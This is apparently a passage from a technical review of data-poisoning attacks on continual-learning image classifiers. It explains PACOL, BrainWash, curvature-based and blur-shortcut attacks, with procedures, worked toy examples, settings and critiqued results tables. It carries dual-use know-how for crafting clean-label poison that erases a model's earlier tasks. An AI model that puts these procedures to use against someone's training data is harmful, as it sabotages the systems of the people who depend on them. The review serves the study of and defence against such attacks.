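In the two-weight model from the previous section, again with made-up numbers, suppose the old task has left the weights at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, and the loss is half the squared error. The old sample is the input (1, 0), and flipping its label from 1 to −1 gives the gradient (2, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so this sample lowers $w_1$, the weight the old task depends on. The clean new sample, the input (0, 1) with label 1, gives the gradient (0, −1), which raises $w_2$ and does not change $w_1$.

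With a noise bound of 0.1, the attacker can change the new input to (−0.1, 0.9) and keep its label. The model predicts −0.1 for it, so the error is −1.1 and the gradient is (0.11, −0.99). Training on this sample still raises $w_2$ almost as fast as before, but it now also lowers $w_1$. The usual measure of imitation is cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The noise has raised it from 0 to only 0.11, so the imitation is still poor.

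The example also shows why an imitation does less harm than the flipped sample. If training continues on the flipped sample without a penalty, $w_1$ falls until the model predicts −1 for the old input. If training continues on the altered new sample, the gradient vanishes once the model predicts 1 for that sample. The weights are then about 0.87 and 1.21, and the old prediction has dropped only from 1 to 0.87. So an image that imitates the flipped gradient at the start of training may stop imitating it long before training ends.

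An attacker has more freedom with real networks, because an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels to adjust. In Li and Ditzler's procedure, the attacker takes the victim's current network, computes the gradient of a batch of flipped old images and keeps it as the reference. The attacker then computes the gradient of a batch of new images, works out how each pixel should change to bring that gradient closer in direction to the reference, and moves every pixel by a small fixed amount. The attacker repeats this 240 times. A batch of 500 images took about 1.8 seconds on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to poison a stream of data as it arrives.

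Li and Ditzler always targeted the first task and poisoned between 5% and 20% of every later task, with ε at 0.1. On MNIST Fellowship, EWC's accuracy on the digits fell from 66.7% to 61.2% with 5% poison and to 53.3% with 15%, while accuracy on each of the other two tasks moved by about a point. (At 20%, the published figures for EWC and a variant called online EWC are identical on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error.) On rotated MNIST, 20% poison reduced accuracy on the first task from 59.0% to 44.8% for Synaptic Intelligence, but only from 73.2% to 67.1% for EWC. Li and Ditzler suggest that EWC held up better because it stores separate importance estimates for each old task, but they didn't test this explanation.

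### What PACOL adds

PACOL keeps the idea but changes the procedure in several ways. The most important change deals with the fading of the imitation. Li and Ditzler's attacker fits the noise to one set of weights. In PACOL, the attacker fits the noise for 40 steps, trains a copy of the model on the resulting images, fits the noise again at the new weights, and repeats this loop ten or fifteen times. The final images should then do harm at many stages of the victim's training. This resembles Han and colleagues' recorded path, but the attacker still only compares gradients and never calculates how accurate the victim will be on the old task.

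On the MNIST benchmarks, Liu and Ditzler instead minimise the squared distance between the gradients, which takes their size into account. Cosine similarity ignores size, so two gradients can match perfectly even if one moves the weights ten times as far. For colour images, Liu and Ditzler return to cosine similarity.

Neither version of the attack uses the victim's penalty or its replay generator. Liu and Ditzler leave these out on purpose so that the same poison works against any learner. As a result, the attacker can't anticipate which changes the penalty will block, and an imitation may match the flipped gradient mostly in weights that EWC barely allows to move.

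### How much the attacker needs to know

Liu and Ditzler test three attackers with different knowledge. The white-box attacker has the victim's current weights, the new task's data and the target task's training data. The gray-box attacker knows the network's design but not its weights, and trains a substitute model on a separate set of images from the old task because it doesn't have the exact old images. The black-box attacker doesn't know the network's design either, so it uses a substitute with a different design. For example, the substitute has 100 units in each hidden layer when the victim is the digit classifier, which has 400, and it is a VGG network, an older design, when the victim is a residual network.

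The term "black-box" understates this attacker's access, since the attacker still has the new task's data and a collection of images from the task to be erased.

In these experiments the attacker poisoned tasks 4 and 5 and aimed at task 1. The noise bound was 0.1 for the three penalty methods and 16 of 255 brightness steps, or about 0.06, for generative replay. Split SVHN consists of house numbers photographed by Google Street View, two digits per task. The table gives accuracy on task 1 in per cent, with 5% of the two tasks poisoned:

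| Learner and benchmark | Clean | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated MNIST | 63.2 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 33.0 |
| Online EWC, rotated MNIST | 64.8 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 32.4 |
| Synaptic Intelligence, rotated MNIST | 54.5 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 21.4 |
| Generative replay, rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 16.5 |
| Generative replay, split MNIST | 87.1 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 4.3 |
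| Generative replay, split SVHN | 71.0 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 |

The white-box attack lowers accuracy in every row, but only by about an eighth (generative replay on rotated MNIST) to two-fifths (online EWC) as much as flipped labels do. The largest drop is more than 21 points, for generative replay on split MNIST. Most of that drop occurs with only 1% poison, which lowers accuracy to 71.9%.

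Against generative replay at this level of poison, the white-box attack did the most harm on rotated MNIST, which agrees with Liu and Ditzler's statement that it is the most harmful attack. On split MNIST and split SVHN, the black-box attack did slightly more harm, but the margins of error are 3 to 4 points, so these results can't be used to rank the three attackers. Knowing the victim's exact weights therefore seems to help the attacker little against generative replay. It helps more against EWC, where the white-box attack caused a drop of 7.5 points and the black-box attack a drop of 3.6. The black-box result is within the margin of error of the clean one, and with 1% poison the white-box result is too.

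The attack nearly fails on split CIFAR-10. With 5% poison, the white-box attack lowered generative replay's accuracy on task 1 only from 78.3% to 75.6%. Flipped labels also did little on this dataset. With 3% poison they reduced accuracy to 71.9%, compared with 20.1% on split SVHN. An attack that imitates flipped samples can't be expected to do more than the samples themselves, so the difficulty of matching a deep network's gradient on colour photographs, which is greater than on digits, does not fully explain the weak result. It is unclear why flipped labels have so little effect on generative replay here.

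Damage outside the target task was usually small. Under the white-box attack, EWC's accuracy stayed within about 2 points of its clean value on tasks 3 to 5 and fell 3.5 points on task 2. Synaptic Intelligence lost 6 points on task 2, half as much as on the target. PACOL has nothing like the second part of Han and colleagues' attack loss, which protects the other tasks, so it is unsurprising that damage spreads between similar rotations.

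### The cost of needing old data

Pawlak and colleagues list six earlier attacks and say that four of them need data from several tasks: the first backdoor attack by Umer and colleagues and the three clean-label attacks described here. They also say that all three clean-label attacks need access to the model, and they consider both requirements unrealistic. The claim about model access is too broad for PACOL, because its gray-box and black-box attackers never see the model.

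The objection about old data is strong, because the victim has often discarded the data as private or licensed, and an outsider would have trouble getting them. It is weaker when the attacker is a supplier who delivered task 1 and now delivers task 5, since the supplier may still have its own copies. It is also weaker when the old task is common, such as reading digits or recognising vehicles. PACOL's gray-box results suggest that similar images from elsewhere would work, though Liu and Ditzler drew their substitute images from the same benchmark, which is the easiest case. An attacker who wanted to make a hospital's model forget a rare disease would still have to find scans of that disease. Abbasi and colleagues later removed the need for old data by reconstructing a substitute from the model, as the next section describes.

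An attacker who has the old data and controls the labels would also have little reason to use any of these methods, because flipping labels does much more damage. Clean-label noise makes sense for an attacker who has the old images but whose samples others will label or inspect. Such attackers are a narrower group than the papers' descriptions of the threat suggest.

### Tiny benchmarks and weak baselines

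Almost all the large effects come from experiments on handwritten digits, most of them in networks with two hidden layers. The one test of a clean-label attack on photographs of everyday objects lowered the victim's performance by less than 3 points. No one has shown that these methods can erase a task from a model of practical size.

The clean baselines also vary so much that the losses are hard to interpret. On task 1 of rotated MNIST, EWC without any attack scored 88% for Umer and Polikar, 73% for Li and Ditzler and 63% for Liu and Ditzler. The rotations were random and the training settings differed, including the strength of the penalty. But a learner that loses a third of its accuracy on images as simple as MNIST's before any attack isn't a good stand-in for a system that someone would deploy.

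The results tables in Li and Ditzler and in Liu and Ditzler have no entry for random noise, either. PACOL's white-box attack lowered EWC's accuracy by 7.5 points. Han and colleagues' random-noise control lowered it by almost 4, but with twice the noise bound and on a different benchmark. A random-noise control for PACOL might show almost no loss, since the attacker altered only a twentieth of the images, but without one nobody can tell how much of the smaller losses is due to the design of the noise.

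Both pairs of researchers say the attacker can choose which task to attack, but they always target the first one. The model learned that task longest ago, and under the penalty methods on rotated MNIST it is usually among the tasks the model remembers worst even with clean data. They do not test whether the same noise could erase a task that the model learned recently and still knows well.

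## Can an attacker erase old tasks without ever seeing their data?

The clean-label attacks described so far need images from the task the attacker wants to erase, or images like them. BrainWash, an attack by Abbasi and colleagues, removes this requirement. The attacker has the victim's current model and the data for the next task, but has none of the old data and doesn't know which penalty the victim uses or how strong it is. They give the example of a home robot that learns one room after another. If someone tampers with the images of a new room, the robot does worse in the rooms it already knew after learning the new one. BrainWash tries to damage all the old tasks at once, while earlier attacks targeted a single task.

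In most of the experiments, the victim model has a separate output layer, called a head, for each task. All the heads sit on top of shared layers, and the model is given the correct head to use for each test image. Training on a new task doesn't change the old heads, so the noise can harm old tasks only by changing the shared layers. An old head fails when those layers no longer produce the features it was trained on.

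### Reconstructing images from the model

The attacker first makes substitutes for the missing data by model inversion. Unlike in ordinary training, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image's pixels until the model assigns the image to a chosen class. The attacker doesn't need to know what the old classes were, because the number of outputs in each head shows how many there are.

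Many images that look nothing like a photograph would also satisfy the model, so the attacker adds terms that favour realistic ones. For a batch of $M$ images with randomly chosen labels $\hat y^j$ from old task $t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x^1,\dots,x^M}\;\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[L\big(x^j,\hat y^j;\theta^{\text{old}},\psi_t\big)+\alpha_1\,\text{TV}(x^j)+\alpha_2\,\lVert x^j\rVert_2\Big]+\alpha_3\sum_{l}\Big[\lVert\mu_l-m_l\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_l^2-v_l\rVert^2\Big].$$

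$\theta^{\text{old}}$ stands for the shared layers and $\psi_t$ for the head of task $t$. The first term is the model's error on the chosen labels. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images. The next term favours small pixel values, and the α's set the weights of these two terms.

The last sum uses information that many networks already store. A batch-normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through it, using a running mean $m_l$ and variance $v_l$ of what it received during training. The attacker looks for images whose mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ match these stored values at every such layer $l$. This idea comes from *Dreaming to Distill* (2019), which introduced a way to synthesise detailed training-like images from a trained network alone. In a continual learner, the running averages normally reflect the most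 recent task more than the first one, so they may be a poor guide to the oldest images. Abbasi and colleagues state that their inversion doesn't rely heavily on this term. The example command in their published code uses 128 images and 10,000 adjustment steps.

The two-weight model from earlier sections shows why the extra preferences help. After training on the old task, its weights are 1 and 0, so its prediction is the first input value. The attacker wants an input for which the model predicts 1, and (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −7) all qualify, but only (1, 0) is the real old sample. A mild preference for small values leads the attacker very close to it.

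### Choosing the noise

The attacker then looks for noise that makes training on the new task raise the error on the reconstructed images. With $\hat x_t^{\,j}$ for the $j$-th reconstructed image of task $t$, and $T$ for the task under attack, the problem is

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(\hat x_t^{\,j},\hat y_t^{\,j};\,\theta(\delta),\psi_t\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta),\psi_T(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta,\psi_T}\;\sum_i L\big(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta,\psi_T\big).$$

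This is the two-level problem from the first section with two changes. Reconstructed images replace the old data in the upper line. The lower line omits the penalty, so the attacker models the victim as training without any protection against forgetting.

An attacker who solves this problem is "reckless", since nothing in it limits the damage to the new task. That is good enough if the victim deploys the model without testing it. The "cautious" attacker mentioned earlier subtracts the trained model's error on clean new images from the score:

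$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(\hat x_t^{\,j},\hat y_t^{\,j};\,\theta(\delta),\psi_t\big)\;-\;\gamma\sum_i L\big(x_i,\,y_i;\,\theta(\delta),\psi_T(\delta)\big).$$

A larger γ makes the attacker more careful. The lower line and the noise bound stay the same.

### Looking one step ahead

As with the general two-level problem, the attacker can't solve either version exactly. Huang and Geiping (2020), in *MetaPoison*, had got around this in ordinary poisoning with a technique from meta-learning, the study of how to train models so that they learn new tasks quickly. The attacker simulates only a few training steps. Abbasi and colleagues use a single one in all their experiments:

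$$\theta(\delta)\approx\theta^{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta^{\text{old}};\,x+\delta,\,y\big).$$

The attacker sets the shared layers to the victim's current weights, gives the new task a head with random values, and takes one training step on the noisy images. The attacker then measures the error on the reconstructed images and works out how each pixel's noise affected it. After adjusting the noise, the attacker starts again from the same weights. The example command repeats this process for 5,000 passes.

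One step is a tiny part of the victim's training on a task, which takes about 6,000 steps with the published settings (20 passes through 5,000 CIFAR-100 images in batches of 16). Han and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, simulated updates from several points along the training path.

An attacker who simulates only the first training step doesn't need to know the penalty. EWC penalizes the squared distance from the old weights, and this penalty has zero gradient at those weights. The first step is therefore the same with or without EWC, whatever the value of λ. From the second step on, the penalty pulls the weights back, and a simulation without it no longer matches the victim's training. Only experiments can show whether noise fitted to the first step still does harm after thousands more.

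In the two-weight model with a noise bound of 0.1, an attacker who has correctly reconstructed the old sample (1, 0) changes the new sample's first value from 0 to −0.1. As in the last section, a training step then lowers the first weight by 0.11 times the step size. An attacker who had wrongly reconstructed the old sample as (1, 1) would try to move the sum of the two weights away from 1, and the best noise for that changes the first value only to −0.05. The attack still works, but the old prediction falls about half as fast.

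### What happened to EWC

Abbasi and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. They split CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet into ten tasks each, and tinyImageNet into twenty. Every task has ten classes, so random guessing within a task scores 10%. miniImageNet contains 60,000 photographs of 84×84 pixels, and tinyImageNet contains 100,000 of 64×64 pixels.

The victims used five regularisation-based methods, each with its best value of λ: EWC, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), Riemannian Walk (RWALK), Active Forgetting of Negative Transfer (AFEC) and Auxiliary Networks in Continual Learning (ANCL). Each victim learned every task but the last from clean images. The last task's images were clean, all poisoned, or all altered with uniform noise, which shifted each pixel by a random amount within the bound.

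With a clean last task, EWC's backward transfer on CIFAR-100 was −5.2. The reckless attack lowered it to −12.6 at ε = 0.1 and to −29.1 at ε = 0.3. The victim learned the first nine tasks from the same clean data in each case, so the poison at ε = 0.3 lowered their final accuracy by about 24 points on average. If those tasks had started near 68%, the accuracy of the clean tenth task, they would have ended near 40%. That is a severe loss, but the old tasks were not erased, since guessing among ten classes would give only about 10%.

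The results for all five methods on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3 follow, with backward transfer first and accuracy on clean test images of the new task in brackets:

| Last task | EWC | AFEC | ANCL | MAS | RWALK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 (68.3) | −2.9 (65.6) | −0.1 (81.5) | −1.8 (62.6) | −6.0 (70.1) |
| Uniform noise | −12.2 (57.5) | −14.4 (52.4) | −3.6 (68.5) | −9.6 (67.5) | −25.5 (48.8) |
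| Cautious attack | −24.7 (42.2) | −24.2 (49.0) | −6.2 (53.8) | −22.8 (50.7) | −32.5 (47.0) |
| Reckless attack | −29.1 (25.5) | −24.6 (36.9) | −30.4 (44.3) | −17.9 (45.0) | −21.6 (53.5) |

### The cautious attacker is not very cautious

Against EWC, the cautious attack at ε = 0.3 caused almost as much forgetting as the reckless one, but it also cut accuracy on the new task from 68.3% to 42.2%. A trainer who had seen nine similar tasks reach much higher accuracy would have good reason to investigate the tenth. Across the three image collections and five methods, the cautious attack at this bound lowered new-task accuracy by at least 11.9 points. In the worst case, EWC on tinyImageNet, new-task accuracy fell from 53.0% to 11.6%, barely better than guessing, compared with 16.2% under the reckless attack.

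The attacker does better at ε = 0.1. For RWALK on tinyImageNet, the cautious attack lowered backward transfer from −14.1 to −25.9 and took only 1.8 points off the new task. This is the closest the cautious version of BrainWash comes to working as intended, but it is an exception. Over the 15 combinations, the median loss on the new task at this bound was about 14 points.

All these accuracies are for clean test images. A supplier of the training images may also supply the victim's test images, and could add noise to both. The victim might then see higher or lower accuracy than the published figures.

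The victim could also detect the attack by looking at the images. Abbasi and colleagues limit the noise to keep the changes inconspicuous, but ε = 0.3 lets every pixel change by more than 76 of 255 brightness steps. Anyone who opened a few files would probably notice noise at that level. Even ε = 0.1 allows about 25 steps, three times as much as the image-protecting noise described earlier.

The cautious attacker should cause less forgetting than the reckless one, since it has to meet a second goal with the same amount of noise. But in 9 of the 30 comparisons at the two bounds, the cautious attack caused more. Against RWALK on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3, it lowered backward transfer to −32.5, compared with −21.6 for the reckless attack. So the reckless noise can't have been the most harmful noise available. The single simulated step may have led the attacker to a poor solution, or the results may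 vary a lot from run to run. The results table has no margins of error, but some of its entries suggest sizeable variation. For example, EWC's new-task accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 56.8% to 64.2% when random noise at ε = 0.1 was added to the training images.

### How much of the damage comes from the design?

Unlike two of the earlier attacks, BrainWash has a random-noise control for every method and collection, which makes it possible to separate the effect of aiming the noise from the effect of having noise at all. The next table gives the extra forgetting, in percentage points, that the reckless attack caused beyond uniform noise of the same size:

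| Method | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.3 | miniImageNet, ε = 0.1 | miniImageNet, ε = 0.3 | tinyImageNet, ε = 0.1 | tinyImageNet, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 7.5 | 16.9 | 21.6 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 |
| AFEC | 5.2 | 10.2 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| ANCL | 4.2 | 26.8 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 12.6 |
| MAS | 4.6 | 8.3 | 23.4 | 19.6 | 11.1 | 20.0 |
| RWALK | 9.4 | −3.9 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 11.1 | 3.5 |

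The attack beat random noise in 29 of the 30 cases, by about 12 points on average. The exception is RWALK on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3, where uniform noise did more harm (−25.5) than the reckless attack (−21.6). Given the variation in the results, a gap of 4 points doesn't prove that random noise is more harmful there. But the attack's advantage is also small for RWALK on the other two datasets at this bound, so any strong noise would have caused most of RWALK's loss at ε = 0.3.

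The evidence for the attack is cleaner at ε = 0.1, although the measured effects are smaller. Random noise of that size changed backward transfer by less than 3 points in every case, sometimes improving it. The reckless attack lowered it by 3.5 to 23.6 points compared with clean training, so nearly all of that damage comes from the design of the noise.

Strong random noise may do harm by changing the running means and variances in batch-normalisation layers. These update as the network processes the noisy images, and the penalty doesn't limit them because it applies only to the weights. Old images would then be rescaled by the wrong amounts even if every important weight stayed the same. Abbasi and colleagues don't separate this effect from changes in the weights, and it could account for part of the damage from their own noise too.

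Random noise is also a low bar. For EWC on CIFAR-100, the researchers therefore added three existing poisoning methods, none of them designed for continual learners:

| Noise on the last task | Backward transfer | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.2 | 68.3 |
| Deep Confuse | −19.4 | 10.0 |
| Unlearnable Examples | −21.4 | 3.7 |
| MetaPoison | −22.9 | 35.3 |
| BrainWash, reckless | −29.1 | 25.5 |

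Deep Confuse uses a trained network to generate the noise, and Unlearnable Examples makes images useless for training. The three older methods caused 14 to 18 points of extra forgetting, compared with 24 for BrainWash. It is unclear from the published comparison whether all four methods used the same noise bound. If they did, an attacker who ignores the old tasks can still cause well over half of the damage, and targeting those tasks adds 6 to 10 points.

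### Is ANCL resistant?

Abbasi and colleagues report that ANCL and RWALK resisted the attack notably better than the other methods. They base this on miniImageNet at ε = 0.3, where the reckless attack lowered ANCL's backward transfer only to −14.1, while EWC, AFEC and MAS ended between −34 and −39. ANCL also did best on tinyImageNet. But on CIFAR-100, the same attack lowered ANCL's backward transfer from −0.1 to −30.4, the largest drop of the five methods.

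ANCL's good result on miniImageNet also seems to come partly from a failure to learn the new task. Its accuracy on that task fell from 74.5% to 21.4%, the steepest drop of any method on miniImageNet. A model that learns little from a poisoned task is likely to overwrite less of what it learned before.

The CIFAR-100 result is hard to interpret. The cautious attack on the same learner lowered backward transfer only to −6.2, so a modest change in the attacker's objective made a difference of 24 points. When the researchers repeated the reckless attack on a different network, RegNetX, ANCL went from −7.0 to −17.6. They offer this as evidence that the attack doesn't depend on the architecture. It worked on both networks, but the loss was only about a third as large on RegNetX. The notes to Abbasi and colleagues' published code list the other four methods but not ANCL, which makes its result harder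 to check. This evidence is too weak to call ANCL either "resistant" or "most vulnerable".

### Real images were no better than reconstructed ones

To find out how much the attacker loses by not having the old data, Abbasi and colleagues ran the attack on EWC and CIFAR-100 with three different stand-ins for the past. They report forgetting, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed:

| What the attacker used for the old tasks | Forgetting |
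|---|---|
| No attack | 5.2 |
| Images reconstructed without the extra preferences | 23.6 |
| Images reconstructed with them | 28.8 |
| Real old images | 28.2 |

The attacker did no better with the real images than with reconstructed ones. This is the paper's most important result, because it means deleting old data doesn't stop an attacker from targeting the old tasks. A hospital may destroy every scan from a finished project, but the model it trained on them still contains what the attacker needs. The reconstructed images only have to depend on the same weights as the real ones, so that noise that raises the model's error on the reconstructions also raises it on the real images. The attacker doesn't have to recover any particular scan.

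The crude reconstructions also did fairly well, which the researchers take as a sign that the attack is robust to the choice of inversion method. But MetaPoison, an older attack that uses no reconstructed images, caused 22.9 points of forgetting on the same benchmark, compared with 23.6 for the crude reconstructions. Crude reconstructions may therefore add almost nothing, and good ones about 5 points more. The experiment covers one method and one image collection, apparently at the larger noise bound, where untargeted noise already causes a lot of forgetting. Repeating it at ε = 0.1 would better test what the reconstructions contribute.

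### How much poison, and when

In another test, Abbasi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into five tasks and poisoned different shares of the last one. Forgetting increased with both the share poisoned and the noise bound, and they conclude that even a small share can be effective. They give the shares as percentages of all five tasks, so "20%" means that every image in the last task carries noise and "2%" means that a tenth of them do. The 2% result is more relevant to a supplier who provides only part of a task.

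They also asked whether a model is easier to damage early or late in its life. They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, poisoned the 10th, 15th or 20th, and measured forgetting straight afterwards. The last column below multiplies the extra forgetting by the number of earlier tasks:

| Poisoned task | Forgetting, clean | Forgetting, poisoned | Extra per earlier task | Extra summed over earlier tasks |
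|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.4 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 145 |
| 15th | 2.2 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 174 |
| 20th | 2.2 | 14.0 | 11.9 | 226 |

The attack works at all three points, but its average effect shrinks as the sequence grows. The researchers attribute this to the falling share of poisoned data, since one task is 10% of the data after ten tasks and 5% after twenty. That explanation doesn't fit well with how the victim learns. During the 20th task, the victim trains only on that task's images, all of which carry noise, just as in the 10th. Another possible cause is that the EWC penalty has more earlier tasks to protect by the 20th task, which makes the weights harder to change. Although a later attack does less damage to each old task on average, there are more old tasks, and the total damage rises by more than half between the 10th task and the 20th.

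The researchers also varied λ and attacked learners that store old examples, which a later section takes up.

### The attacker still needs the model

BrainWash does not need data from the old tasks, but the attacker must have the victim's weights from after the last clean task and prepare the noise before the victim starts the next one. This is easy if the victim publishes each version of the model, and plausible for an insider. A supplier who only delivers images would normally have no access to the weights. Pawlak and colleagues object to this requirement, although they count BrainWash among the attacks that need data from only one task.

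Nobody has shown how closely the attacker's copy must match the victim's model. PACOL often worked nearly as well when the attacker used a separately trained substitute, but Abbasi and colleagues always give the attacker the victim's own weights. A substitute would be harder to get in their setting, since the attacker has no old data to train one on. Testing the attack with an outdated copy of the victim's model, say from two tasks earlier, would be more realistic.

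Hu and Duan also assume an attacker with the current model and the current data but no old data, and their attack does not reconstruct images. It uses curvature, a measure of how sharply each old task's loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. For small changes, the harm to the old tasks depends on how far the noise pushes the trained weights and how steeply the old losses rise in that direction. The attacker chooses the noise that makes the product of the two largest. The calculation is exact if every loss is a simple parabola, and approximate for a deep network. It includes the victim's penalty, which BrainWash leaves out, so this attacker has to know more about the training method. The attacker also needs the old tasks' curvature, which Hu and Duan propose estimating from the current model with standard approximations.

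## Can one poisoned task also harm later learning?

The attacks described so far target tasks the model has already learned. Poison could also make the model worse at learning later, clean tasks. Pawlak and colleagues (2025, published in conference proceedings in 2026) report that a single blurred task had this effect. Kluss and Bunzel designed attacks meant to block a particular future task.

A model can learn its sixth task worse than its second even without poisoned data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reviews evidence that training on a sequence of tasks can itself reduce a network's ability to learn new ones. The harm from poison is therefore the difference between two runs of the same sequence, one with the poison and one without, which is how both groups of researchers measure it.

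### An attacker with one batch of pictures

Pawlak and colleagues imagine a trainer who buys data from several suppliers, one of them malicious. That supplier never sees the model or anyone else's data and doesn't know when the trainer will use its batch, so it can only apply ready-made distortions to its images. These come from a public collection that researchers normally use to test how well classifiers handle degraded images. The collection includes blur, random noise, low contrast, coarse pixels and JPEG compression, each in five strengths, and the labels stay correct.

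The simplest version, BASE, applies one distortion to every image in the task. BAIT applies it to every image in only half of the classes. MULTIBASE and MULTIBAIT spread five different distortions over the same classes as BASE and BAIT, respectively.

If an attacker blurs only five of the ten classes in task 4 of the running example, blur alone narrows the answer to five classes. Training favours any feature that lowers the error, so the network may learn to rely on this cue, known as a shortcut, instead of the objects themselves. On sharp test images, the shortcut points to the wrong classes. BASE blurs every image, so blur cannot serve as a shortcut within the task. BASE can do harm only by removing detail and by making the new images unlike the old ones.

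### Evidence that networks learn the blur

Experiments on ordinary training show how strong this shortcut can be. In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) blurred the CIFAR-10 training images to stop others from learning from them. A network trained with the same blur on every image still reached 90.5% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.7% after clean training, but accuracy fell to 18.5% when each class had a different blur. The network had learned to recognise the blurs. It classified 99.9% of test images correctly when they carried the blur of their own class, and only 2.5% when the researchers swapped the blurs between classes. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) confirms this by recovering much of the lost accuracy after randomly sharpening the images, which breaks the link between blur and label, and filtering out certain frequencies.

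Pawlak and colleagues found a similar pattern after using BAIT on a two-class task in CIFAR-10. The final model almost never predicted the class whose training images had been blurred, and far too often predicted the other class, which had not been blurred.

Their joint-training results also fit this explanation. When they blurred all ten classes of one CIFAR-100 task, a jointly trained model classified only 1.0% of that task's clean test images correctly. In joint training, blur separates those ten classes from the other 90, so it works as a shortcut even though all ten are blurred. LwF trained on the same ten blurred classes without sharp images from the other classes alongside them, and it classified 45.5% correctly.

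### How a shortcut could spoil the next task

A small model, again with made-up numbers, shows how the damage might spread. The model predicts $w_sx_s+w_bx_b$. The first input, $x_s$, describes an object's shape and is 0.5 for class A and −0.5 for class B. The second, $x_b$, is 1 for a blurred image and −1 for a sharp one. The correct output is 1 for A and −1 for B.

If all the training images are sharp, the only weights that fit are $w_s=2$ and $w_b=0$, so the model relies on shape alone. Suppose the attacker now blurs class A. The training inputs become (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), and many pairs of weights fit them. Training that starts with both weights at zero ends at $w_s=0.4$ and $w_b=0.8$, because blur is the stronger signal. For a clean image of A, which has inputs (0.5, −1), the model then predicts

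$$0.4\times0.5-0.8\times1=-0.6,$$

which means B. It still classifies clean images of B correctly. This is the pattern that Pawlak and colleagues saw in CIFAR-10.

The next task is clean, and its classes C and D differ in shape exactly as A and B did. The victim minimises half the mean squared error plus a penalty of half the squared distance from the old weights. Training ends at $w_s=0.72$ and $w_b=0.4$. The model predicts −0.04 for C and −0.76 for D, where the correct outputs are 1 and −1. It narrowly misclassifies C even though all of C's training images were clean. If the earlier task had been clean too, the weights would have stayed at 2 and 0, and both predictions would have been exactly correct.

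In the same model, the bait should fail if the weights are already 2 and 0, because the model then predicts the poisoned samples perfectly and training on them changes nothing. The model learns the shortcut only if it hasn't yet learned the useful feature. Real networks usually fall in between, since they need some new features for new classes but can reuse many old ones.

### What one blurred task did to LwF

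In the main experiment, Pawlak and colleagues blurred the fourth of the six CIFAR-100 tasks. The victim used LwF, which keeps the network's outputs for old classes roughly constant. The table gives the final percentage accuracy on clean test images. The overall average weights each task equally, although the first has 50 classes and the others ten. The BASE and BAIT figures for tasks 1 to 3 are derived from the other columns.

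| Task 4 data | Tasks 1–3 | Task 4 | Tasks 5–6 | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.6 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| BASE | 17.3 | 45.5 | 68.6 | 39.1 |
| BAIT | 23.5 | 44.3 | 62.3 | 39.9 |

The two attacks did about the same damage overall but affected different tasks. BASE lowered scores on the earlier tasks by about 13 points and on the later ones by only 1. BAIT lowered both by about 7 points, with half as many altered images. Pawlak and colleagues found the same contrast when they replaced blur with other distortions. They hypothesize that a shortcut hinders later learning more than a general change in the images does. This agrees with the constructed model, but none of their experiments isolates the cause.

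Using several distortions at once usually weakened the attack. Overall accuracy was 40.5% under MULTIBASE and 43.2% under MULTIBAIT, higher than under the single-blur versions. On the later tasks alone, however, MULTIBASE did more harm than BASE, with a loss of 3.6 points compared with 1.1. This fits the shortcut explanation, because when an attacker spreads five distortions over ten classes, each distortion marks only a few classes and gives the network a cue that BASE doesn't.

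### Other learners and other images

Pawlak and colleagues repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10, on Tiny ImageNet, and with two other learners. One was EWC. The other, Learning without Memorizing (LwM), adds to LwF's penalty a second one on changes in which parts of an image the network relies on. The next table gives the change in final accuracy on the tasks after the poisoned one, in percentage points:

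| Learner and images | BASE | BAIT | MULTIBASE | MULTIBAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | +1.5 | −13.7 | – | – |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | −1.1 | −7.4 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| LwF, Tiny ImageNet | −7.3 | −3.9 | −1.3 | −6.7 |
| LwM, CIFAR-10 | +1.7 | −12.6 | – | – |
| LwM, CIFAR-100 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −4.9 | −4.4 |
| EWC, CIFAR-10 | +5.5 | +0.9 | – | – |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.7 | −0.6 |

On both CIFAR datasets, BAIT clearly harmed later learning under LwF and LwM. The two learners' results are so similar that LwM adds little independent evidence. The order reversed on Tiny ImageNet, where BASE harmed later tasks almost twice as much as BAIT, and MULTIBAIT also did more harm than BAIT. Blurring half of the classes is therefore not a generally better way to hinder later learning. Pawlak and colleagues attribute BASE's greater overall strength on Tiny ImageNet to the larger number of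 classes, with 20 in the poisoned task and 200 in all. They don't explain why BAIT got weaker.

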